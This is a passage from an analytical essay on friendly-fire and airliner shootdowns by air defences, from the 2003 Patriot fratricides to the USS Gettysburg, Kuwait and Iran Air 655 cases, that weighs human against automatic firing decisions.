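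After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved it. Trench Art adds that commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF signal, which was more reliable.

No Patriot unit fired again during the invasion, so the new rule did prevent another shootdown. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, and the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, people on the ground might have died because of the rule. Before the rule, Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one.

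As a longer-term repair, the Army wrote a software package called PDB-6 to correct many of the faults of 2003. It tested the package in 2006, along with a new fire coordination centre at battalion level. The centre reflected a view that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle safely. According to Hawley's 2007 study, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Tracks disappeared or became attached to the wrong object, and units lost their network connections. The official request to release the software nevertheless made little mention of the human performance problems.

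### Patriot already had authority only over missiles

In one respect, the 2003 force operated under a stricter rule than the one in the later Patriot manual, because it had no role against aircraft. The battery that hit the Tornado could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, and the batteries that tracked the F/A-18 were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Both shootdowns happened within that limit because the aircraft were labelled as missiles, and the crews and software responded to those labels.

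A rule based on target type relies on the label the software assigns, so limiting automatic fire to missiles does not protect an aircraft mislabelled as a missile. Suppose that friendly aircraft produce 100,000 tracks and the software labels ten of them as missiles. The rule protects the other 99,990 from an automatic launch, which is a large benefit if the battery would otherwise have fired at unidentified aircraft. In 2003, however, the mislabelled aircraft were the only friendly ones that Patriot was likely to shoot at.

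So a missile-only rule needs a second safeguard, and the right one differs between the two cases. For the Tornado, narrower criteria for classifying a track as a missile might have been enough. The system could also have required a track to fit the missile profile for longer before labelling it a missile, since the board thought the jet would soon have stopped fitting it. For the F/A-18, the software could have blocked automatic fire at anything flying at a jet's speed, but this would have worked only if the track showed the jet's real speed. If interference had created a false track with the speed of a missile, the battery would have needed to check for friendly aircraft near the interceptor's path.

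The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors for aircraft, repairs to Mode 4 and more control by operators. It was particularly critical of Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war and had not been robustly fixed. The Tornado was shot down while on the published route home, so a corridor would help in such cases only if the system checked it before classifying an aircraft as a missile.

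### Two shootdowns in eleven engagements

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were fratricides. Hawley loosely called all 11 "ballistic missile engagements" in his 2017 paper, but he gave the correct breakdown in his 2007 study.

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the underlying rate of wrongful engagements precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. If the true rate were 2.3%, the chance of two or more wrongful engagements in 11 would be 2.5%, and if it were 52%, the chance of two or fewer would be about the same. Even this wide range is valid only if the engagements were independent, and they were not, because the crews shared software, training and orders.

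The 18% figure would be a poor measure of the danger to pilots even with a larger sample, because it depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and shot down the same two aircraft, the share would have been about 2%. If Iraq had fired none and Patriot had still shot down the two aircraft, it would have been 100%.

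Friendly flights are a better denominator because each flight is an occasion on which a friendly aircraft could have been hit. The table compares the two denominators and includes a rough count of every possible meeting between a flight and a fire unit. The intervals for the last two rows are based on the assumption that the shootdowns were rare, independent events.

| Compared with | Number | Shootdowns | 95% interval |
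|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by American Patriot units | 11 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| Possible meetings of a sortie with a fire unit | about 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 |

The last row multiplies 41,000 sorties by 60 fire units, as though every flight had passed every unit. This greatly overcounts the encounters, but it illustrates the Defense Science Board's point that even very unlikely failures could bring down an aircraft when there were millions of chances. The middle row also understates the danger, because many flights never came within range of a Patriot. If only half of all flights did, the rate among those would be about 1 in 10,000. The best denominator would be the number of friendly flights through the areas Patriot was defending, but the Board's public summary does not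 give it.

Near misses would provide more information than two shootdowns can. Riggs writes that the radars produced hundreds of false missile tracks, which the Army left out of its published record of the war. Riggs's sources said that on the day after White's death, the battery that had fired at him lost contact with its command centre, and then 15 ballistic missiles appeared on its screen at once. The battery had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If they were right, the battery held fire on more friendly aircraft in one day than the number of targets that American Patriot units engaged in the whole invasion.

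## Shootdowns decided by people: the Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

Supporters of human control expect a person to catch mistakes that a machine would miss. Three recent cases test this, because people seem to have decided to fire in all of them. In February 2024 a German frigate fired at an American drone over the Red Sea and missed. That December an American cruiser there shot down one American jet and nearly hit another. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters. Like the cases Bode and Watts studied, these three cases cannot show how often human control fails.

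### The *Gettysburg* fires on two returning jets

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* ran air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The ships were in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni group attacking shipping there. The cruiser arrived on 18 December 2024. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group when it mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18, according to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

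On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Yemen. The cruiser had not taken part in the planning. The air wing's briefing on air defence did not reach every unit, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025). The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him. He had called his superiors to voice concern. By then the person responsible for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had no reliable plan of where the friendly ones would be.

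The jets were flying back to the carrier late that evening GMT, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. Some of the radio messages about their return were not acknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser's own helicopter was also landing, so the crew reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead might have made up for this, but its radar was also having problems. On the cruiser, two of the returning jets were tagged as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew mistook one of them for a Houthi cruise missile.

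At 11:25 p.m. GMT the cruiser fired an SM-2, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, at an F/A-18F that was approaching the carrier. The two airmen saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The crew of another F/A-18, which had refuelled from the first shortly before, saw the explosion and then a second launch. Their pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

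At 11:25 a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile was. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the air battle for the admiral, took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. Even an immediate order would have come too late for the first jet and perhaps for the second, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. But the delay could still have endangered any other aircraft in the air, since nobody yet knew whether the cruiser would fire again.

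### Faulty equipment that the crew trusted

The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently. According to the investigation, old replies stayed on the screen, while replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode, did not appear. Replies also did not match the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from ships and aircraft. Link 16, the data link over which the jets report their own positions, had broken down repeatedly and was out from about 6 to just after 9 that evening.

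The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. A missing reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the IFF is faulty. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 10% chance that a track is hostile, and that one in ten friendly aircraft fails to reply when the equipment works. If no reply comes, the chance that the track is hostile rises to 53%. If faulty equipment loses the replies of half of all friendly aircraft, a missing reply should raise the chance only to 18%. A crew that wrongly trusts its IFF will therefore be far too confident that the track is hostile, even if it reasons correctly from what is on the screen.

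Other ships had the same fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem linking IFF to Aegis, the computer system that connects a warship's radar, displays and missiles, existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent over $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis.

Too little training together and tiredness made matters worse. An official from the group told investigators that the ships needed more than a two-day group sail to learn how to work together. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) adds that people across the group had limited sleep between long shifts. It is hard to trace any particular decision that night to lack of sleep.

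### Warnings that did not stop the shots

Navy officials blamed the accident partly on a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not press their doubts with the person in charge. The cruiser's crew also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, before the Navy published its findings, and relied on people he did not name. By his account, one operator on the cruiser received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter operation. The jet was mistaken for an incoming missile when the radar found it again afterwards. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the ship's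 software. A woman on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or persistently enough for anyone to act on it.

The Navy's findings later supported Eyer on the faulty IFF, the missing position reports and the weak backup. They make his account of the operators more believable but don't confirm it. If he is right, at least three people knew what the aircraft was, and none of them got through to the captain. Requiring a person to make the decision does not ensure that they have the information others hold.

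Eyer also wrote that the software faults made the shot "inevitable" that night. This is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which either of two operators could have stopped it by speaking up. Navy officials stressed that all four accidents they investigated from the deployment were preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

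The admiral's staff also had a veto. Under what the Navy calls command by negation, the cruiser could fire on its own authority unless the admiral or his watch captain forbade it. This works like automatic mode, except that the supervisors were overseeing a ship's crew instead of software. They still failed in the way Hawley describes.

### The judgment on the captain

Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. They judged him against all the information available to him, including what he could have learned about his defective equipment. That standard is demanding for a man who believed a missile was coming, but it is easier to defend for the weeks before, when he had time to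 find out which systems were failing.

Hodges lost his command in January 2025. Eyer says the Navy did not formally relieve Hodges "for cause", and took this as a sign that responsibility extended well beyond the ship. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. The Navy blacked out the other names and the penalties, so outsiders cannot see how it divided the blame. Still, investigators started from one man's decision and went on to examine software, training and senior commanders, so requiring human approval need not leave the operator with all the blame.

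### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot the jets down during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM) in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM did not name the weapon used.

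The next day, people familiar with the case blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which three people familiar with initial reports also blamed an F/A-18. The Journal reported that a single jet may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. These reports don't contradict CENTCOM, because fighters are part of a country's air defences.

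The damage supports these reports. Video of one F-15E shows it falling without its tail fins. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of six crew members suggested the shots came from behind, probably from heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads. Another video appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, though nobody has confirmed that it is genuine, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). In June the publication The High Side also blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, citing current and former Air Force officials, according to Aydogan's *US F-15E pilot shot down above Iran had survived earlier downing* (2026).

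Some of these reports may share sources, but together with the damage, they make it much more likely that a fighter was responsible than a ground battery. The evidence that only one pilot fired is weaker because it comes mainly from the Journal's early sources.

As of December 2026, neither government appears to have published the outcome of an investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relies on CENTCOM's March report for these losses.

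### How one pilot could make the mistake three times

A former F/A-18 pilot explained to TWZ how the jet fires a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. The pilot selects the missile, the radar locks onto a target, and the pilot gets a cue when the target is in range. The missile launches when the pilot presses the trigger. The former pilot thought someone might launch one missile by accident, but not three.

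TWZ considers it highly improbable that anyone would mistake three F-15Es for Iranian jets at such close range. But the three mistakes need not have been independent. Suppose a pilot wrongly judges friendly jets to be hostile once in 1,000 times. He would get all three wrong about once in a billion times if he judged each aircraft separately, but once in 1,000 if he made a single judgment about the whole formation. A ground controller could have led him to that judgment by calling the jets hostile beforehand. The former pilot raised this possibility, though he found even that barely plausible. TWZ also mentions a deliberate attack, which it finds hard to believe.

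People can see an aircraft and still misidentify it. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s misidentified two American Black Hawk helicopters by sight over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

The day before the shootdown, an Iranian drone that the defences had not detected killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites a source who told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar showed the American jets coming towards them. A missed attack can lead to a mistaken shot in this way, because people who have just been surprised are quicker to take an unknown aircraft for an enemy.

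### Why the Kuwait case is poor evidence about automation

Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presented the incident as a warning about automated weapons. The article mentioned the Journal's report, but said the general view was that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. It also conceded that the public might never learn whether software, people or both were at fault.

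If the later reports are right, no Patriot was involved, and a pilot chose the targets and pressed the trigger each time. Software might still have contributed, for example by mislabelling the F-15Es on a controller's screen, so that people acted on bad data. Nobody has published evidence of this.

New Lines Magazine asked whether all three jets had failed to answer IFF queries. Nobody has said publicly whether their transponders were on, so the question remains open. The former Air Force pilot said that a failure to answer would not have justified firing anyway, because a pilot who gets no friendly reply should go and look at the aircraft and fire only if it shows hostile intent.

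### The German frigate and the American drone

On 27 February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen*, newly arrived in the Red Sea, fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large uncrewed aircraft. Both missed, and the drone carried on with its mission. According to a German report cited in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024), the crew had first asked nearby allies about the aircraft, which was flying with its transponder off.

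Asking other units helps only if one of them knows about the flight. An ally that has no record of a drone can only answer that the drone is not its own, and a crew that hears this from everyone it asks may become more confident that the drone is hostile. Lack of time was probably not the main problem, because a Reaper cruises at under 100 metres per second, about a third of the speed of a subsonic missile. The drone survived only because the missiles fired at it failed.

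### Other losses in the Iran war

The Congressional Research Service lists 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged in the war with Iran, and attributes only the three F-15E losses to friendly fire. It records five American fighters and attack jets as shot down, three of them by an ally. All three were lost in a single incident, so that share is a poor guide to future risk.

The true number of friendly-fire losses could be higher, because the list covers only American aircraft and does not give a cause for each of the at least 45 Reapers lost. Counting any of those Reapers as friendly-fire losses would be guesswork. American forces also destroyed some of their own aircraft on purpose during rescue operations, which does not count as friendly fire.

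### The same faulty data without a human decision

The last column of the table is conjecture throughout, because the answers depend on the firing criteria.

| Case | What people did | What an automatic system might have done |
|---|---|---|
| *Gettysburg*, first two jets | Fired at both and hit one | Fired at both, if it accepted the missile label or could fire at unidentified aircraft |
| *Gettysburg*, third jet | Targeted it but held fire | Fired, unless the label changed or someone stopped it |
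| Kuwait, three F-15Es | Shot down all three | Held fire if the jets answered IFF; otherwise fired if it could target unidentified aircraft |
| *Hessen*, Reaper drone | Asked allies, then fired and missed | Fired sooner if it could target slow drones; held fire if limited to fast missiles |

The *Gettysburg* already had an automatic safeguard. According to Eyer, its missile system sends an IFF query before any shot and does not fire if it receives a valid encrypted reply. The safeguard did not stop either launch, probably because the replies did not get through the ship's faulty software. Automatic fire would have relied on the same replies. Eyer also writes that ships under attack that night had to shoot anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Software following that order would have fired at both jets even if it had not classified them as missiles.

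An F/A-18 lands on a carrier at roughly 70 metres per second, far slower than an anti-ship missile flies. A narrower rule that checked speed might have saved the jets by rejecting the missile label if they had already slowed down, but it might not have worked if they were still descending fast.

Software would have had a clear advantage in both American losses, because neither a belief that every jet had landed nor the deaths of six soldiers the day before would have affected it. But a nervous commander can loosen the software's criteria for firing, and it will then apply the looser criteria to every track.

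If Eyer is right, people on the *Gettysburg* knew that the jet was friendly, but this information didn't reach anyone who could use it. A ship could address this problem with software that blocks fire at any track that someone on watch reports as friendly, until the captain overrules the report.

Such a block would sometimes delay fire at a real missile. If ten people each wrongly reported one hostile missile in 200 as friendly, independently of one another, this would happen with about 5% of missiles. A captain with 48 seconds to decide could usually overrule a wrong report in time. With 8 seconds he might not, so the block should not apply to tracks too fast and too low to be friendly aircraft.

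## Airliners shot down by air defences

One American fighter over the Red Sea escaped the *Gettysburg*'s second missile by accelerating. An airliner could not have done that, and its pilots would probably not have known that anyone was aiming at them. Airliners normally carry no radar warning equipment, so a ship's crew should expect no reaction when they lock their fire-control radar onto one, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew can misread the lack of reaction, because a fighter pilot who detects a radar lock often turns away.

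Airliners also lack encrypted IFF and follow published routes that a battery may not have loaded. They sometimes fly close to fighting that their crews don't know about, because a government has left the airspace open. A total of 802 people died on four airliners that air defences hit between 1988 and 2024.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Fighters used the same airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. Seven minutes after the Airbus took off, the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes.

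The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting only a civil code. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, apparently under a standing procedure. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification saw a military code on a separate IFF display and announced a possible F-14.

That display showed replies from an area that the operator had to move by hand. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not move the area for almost 90 seconds, so the display still covered the airport after the airliner had flown on. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The cruiser's Aegis system never linked the military code to the airliner.

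Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 37 km unless the supposed F-14 turned away. They agreed, but told him to warn it first. When the aircraft reached 37 km, he held fire because his ship had not detected a fighter's radar. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. Then crew members began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might.

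| Distance from the ship | Height on the tapes | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 37 km | about 10,000 feet | One operator said it had started to descend |
| 28 km | about 11,000 feet | One said 11,000 feet, another 7,700 |
| 19 km | 12,950 feet | One said 10,000 feet and falling, another 7,800 |

The airliner did fall through 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Some witnesses had probably seen a real reading and misremembered when. That mistake cannot explain the reports Rogers heard before he fired. Fogarty suggested that an operator had misread his screen, or called out distances that others mistook for altitudes. Two Navy medical officers proposed that the operator, already sure he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously made the data fit an attack.

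The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a distant American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

Fogarty ruled out two aircraft having the same data-link number at the same time, but one aircraft could still have been given another's old number. His timeline shows that about two minutes before the launch, an operator looked up 4474, the airliner's old number, and got data for an aircraft 200 km away flying at 448 knots. The *Vincennes* later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though the tapes never show it much above 385 before the missiles hit. Because 445 is so close to 448, the mix-up is a plausible source of the wrong speed, and perhaps of the supposed descent. If so,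 the system contributed to the crew's error by reusing a number without making the change obvious.

Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal, and pointed out that Rogers's air defence adviser could have checked the height on his own screen. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified, assumed enemy that was approaching and ignoring warnings. If Crowe was right, correct data would not have saved the airliner, and the fault lay largely in a procedure that treated unknown aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise.

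The crew also had poor information about civil flights. The identification operator checked an airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The ship's large display showed the 37 km wide airway as a single line, so Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was some 6 km off the centre. The captain of the nearby frigate *Sides* judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but he did not say so because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

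Crowe put the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner take off during a gunfight nearby. The Iranian boats had been harassing ships for hours, and the control tower gave the pilots no warning. But the American ships had opened fire only four minutes before take-off, so the tower may not have known about the fighting in time to warn them.

### Ukraine International 752

Most of the data on the *Vincennes* were correct, but the crew of an Iranian missile launcher in Tehran in January 2020 had false data from the start.

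Early on 8 January, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq and expected a counterstrike. Later that morning, a Revolutionary Guards air defence unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit appears to have mistaken the airliner for a missile, according to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*.

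Most of the public detail comes from Iran's civil aviation authority, which belongs to the state whose forces shot the plane down. Iran also refused for months to hand the flight recorders to a country able to decode them, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The authority's admissions of mistakes are therefore more convincing than its findings that limit the blame.

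The weapon was a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle. Its crew had moved it about 100 metres and failed to realign it, so every direction it measured was wrong. The error was 107 degrees according to the authority's initial report, cited by Binnie (2020), and 105 degrees according to the final report. DW reported that the authority said this human error "initiated a hazard chain".

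A misalignment of this kind leaves an aircraft's distance and height correct but swings its apparent position around the launcher. If the aircraft is at distance R and the error is θ, it appears to be

2R × sin(θ/2)

away from its true position. With an error of 105 degrees, an airliner 10 km from the launcher seems to be almost 16 km from where it really is. It can be on its normal departure route and still appear in a part of the sky where no airliner belongs, heading in the wrong direction.

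The operator reported the track to his command as a threat and got no reply. He then fired, although Iranian procedure forbids firing without an explicit order. Air traffic controllers could see that the aircraft was on its assigned path, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). The aviation authority's factual account also faulted the operator for not recognising a passenger aircraft. He might have recognised it despite the misalignment, because the track's height, speed and steady climb would still have been roughly accurate.

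The operator's superiors also deserve a large share of the blame. A command post that compares tracks from several units should notice when one unit's whole radar picture is rotated by 105 degrees. Commanders should also have planned for losing contact with a unit, especially on a night when an attack seemed likely.

Iran also chose to let airliners fly. According to the aviation authority, a change in the air defences' alert level allowed scheduled flights to resume. The launcher that fired was evidently still manned and ready, so whoever let the flights resume was relying on every crew near the airport to recognise airliners.

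### Malaysia Airlines 17 and Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when a missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that the weapon was a Buk, a Soviet-designed missile system that can reach airliners at cruising height. Dutch-led criminal investigators found that the launcher came from a Russian army brigade and had fired from a field under separatist control. In 2022 a court in The Hague tried three men in their absence and convicted them of murder, though it thought the launcher's crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

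No public evidence shows that the launcher's data were wrong. The launcher seems to have operated without the separate search radar and command vehicle that normally accompany it, which would have left the crew with a narrow view of the sky and little chance of recognising civilian aircraft.

When Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down at 33,000 feet, Ukraine had closed the airspace only below 32,000 feet. Three days earlier, a Ukrainian military transport had been shot down at about 21,000 feet, beyond the reach of shoulder-fired missiles. The Dutch Safety Board found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely, and it criticised airlines for assuming that open airspace was safe.

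Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024 when something damaged it near Grozny. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan, which is leading the investigation, confirmed external damage in a preliminary report in February 2025. The Russian aviation regulator replied that the report contained no conclusion about the cause and that Russia had not been able to examine the foreign objects from the aircraft, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025).

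An interim report that December said parts of a warhead had probably caused the damage but did not establish where they came from, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Crash Near Aktau*. Kazakhstan was still investigating the following May (Report, *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau*, 2026) and does not appear to have published a final report by December 2026.

Russia has admitted more than the investigators have established. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that a Ukrainian drone had been flying in the area, that the air defence system had had a "technical malfunction", and that two missiles had exploded metres from the airliner. Russian investigators closed their criminal case two months later without holding anyone accountable, according to The Insider.

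The two governments settled the matter in April 2026, but their statement doesn't make clear what went wrong. The English text of the *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), from Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation" of an air defence system. TASS, the Russian state news agency, translated this as an "unintentional strike". "Unintended operation" could mean that the system launched without an order, while "unintentional strike" fits a crew firing at the wrong target. Two missiles exploded so close to the aircraft that the system was probably guiding them towards it, which makes a random launch unlikely. But this doesn't show whether a person or an automatic mode chose the target.

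### Four causes in four shootdowns

| Flight | Wrong data | Right data misread | Missing civil information | Open airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Military code from another aircraft; possibly a reused track number | A climb reported as a descent | Actual departure time; width of the airway | Iran let the flight leave during a naval clash |
| Ukraine International 752 | Directions wrong by 105 degrees | Probably height, speed and climb | No reply from command about the flight | Iran resumed flights while expecting an attack |
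| Malaysia Airlines 17 | None known | Probably | Probably no civil traffic data at the launcher | Ukraine left the sky open above 32,000 feet |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | A malfunction, according to Putin | Unknown | Unknown | Russia let the flight approach Grozny with a drone about |

Open airspace is the only cause with a definite entry for every flight, and the only one that a civilian official could have removed without changing the air defences. The other three causes explain why a particular battery crew failed to recognise an airliner, and they differ so much that no single improvement to radars or training would have dealt with them all.

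### What automatic fire would have changed

Software limited to firing at missiles, using the data Aegis had, would almost certainly not have fired on Iran Air 655. That data showed the aircraft climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots, a flight profile nothing like that of a sea-skimming missile. The cruiser's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode that morning, with a "hold fire" setting on.

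Software allowed to fire at any approaching aircraft labelled "assumed enemy" would have done no better than Rogers and might have fired sooner. He let the aircraft come from 37 km to 19 km before firing, which gave his crew about a minute and a half more to find the mistake. They did not find it, but software with a fixed firing distance would not have given them that extra time.

Fogarty's remark that the system's data might have stopped Rogers from firing is therefore a good argument for showing captains the data directly, but a weak one for letting the system fire. Crowe stressed that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking and that people still had to judge that.

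Automatic fire at unidentified aircraft would have been at least as deadly for Ukraine International 752, because the software would have used the same false directions and would not have called command at all. A mode meant to fire only at missiles might have held fire if its criteria excluded aircraft that climb steadily, but it might still have fired if the criteria were as broad as Patriot's in 2003.

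An automatic lock that required an electronic release from command before each shot would have helped more, because the operator could not have fired when nobody answered. However, the lock would also leave the unit unable to fire in a real attack if the enemy cut its communications. That risk is probably worth taking for a battery next to a civil airport, as long as the airport stays open.

The Buk crew in 2014 seems to have wanted to shoot down an aircraft, so automatically firing at any target that did not answer a military identification signal would not have changed the outcome for Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. A mode that fired only at missiles would probably have spared an airliner cruising at 33,000 feet. In the Azerbaijani case, nobody outside the Russian forces can make the same comparison without knowing which mode the system was in. If it was already firing automatically, this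 was the only one of the four shootdowns in which a machine selected the airliner as a target.

### Closing the airspace

Closing the airspace protects airliners however poorly battery crews perform, because there are no airliners for them to misidentify. It also costs money and strands passengers. The government responsible may be reluctant to order a closure because doing so early can warn an enemy of a planned attack, or because the government is denying that it has lost control of its territory.

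A closure also takes time to work, and it gives little protection to pilots who learn of it when they are already within range of a battery. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second needs 20 minutes to cover 300 km, and many ballistic missiles arrive sooner. Controllers told the crew of the Azerbaijani airliner during the flight that "Carpet", the Russian procedure for shutting airspace to civil aircraft, was in force at Grozny, according to New Dosh's *Kazakhstan's Transport Ministry*.

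Governments sometimes try to keep some airspace open to civilian aircraft by setting a minimum altitude. After the Iran Air shootdown, Fogarty proposed that American ships presume that aircraft crossing the Persian Gulf to or from Iran were harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet. Airliners would climb to that height over land before crossing. Crist rejected Fogarty's proposed message to Iran because officials were already handling the matter through civil aviation channels.

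Fogarty's minimum height was meant to help crews identify airliners, and it could work if every crew knew the rule. Ukraine's minimum height in 2014 was meant to keep airliners out of range, so it stopped protecting them once someone nearby had a Buk, a missile system that could reach aircraft above the limit.

### Giving batteries civil flight data

A battery can receive flight plans and transponder data from air traffic control and match them with its own tracks. Fogarty found that American ships in the Gulf had too little current information of this kind. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week, and individual ships could not keep up with the changes.

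Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and sometimes followed airways, so crews could not treat either as proof that an aircraft was civilian. A match with a particular flight's code, route and departure time is much better evidence, because an attacker would have to copy all three.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much identifying airliners depends on current flight data. Suppose that one in ten unknown aircraft near a battery is hostile and the rest are airliners, and that one in 50 hostile aircraft successfully imitates a listed flight. If the battery has only a printed timetable, perhaps 80% of airliners match it and the others are late or diverted. An aircraft that matches then has a 0.3% chance of being hostile. For one that does not match, such as a late airliner, checking the timetable raises the estimated chance from 10% to 35%.

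With live data that match 99% of airliners, far fewer crews would face this problem. But an aircraft that still failed to match would have a 92% chance of being hostile, just above the 91% threshold worked out earlier for firing at a possible airliner with 200 people on board. The few airliners left unmatched would therefore be more likely to be mistaken for enemies.

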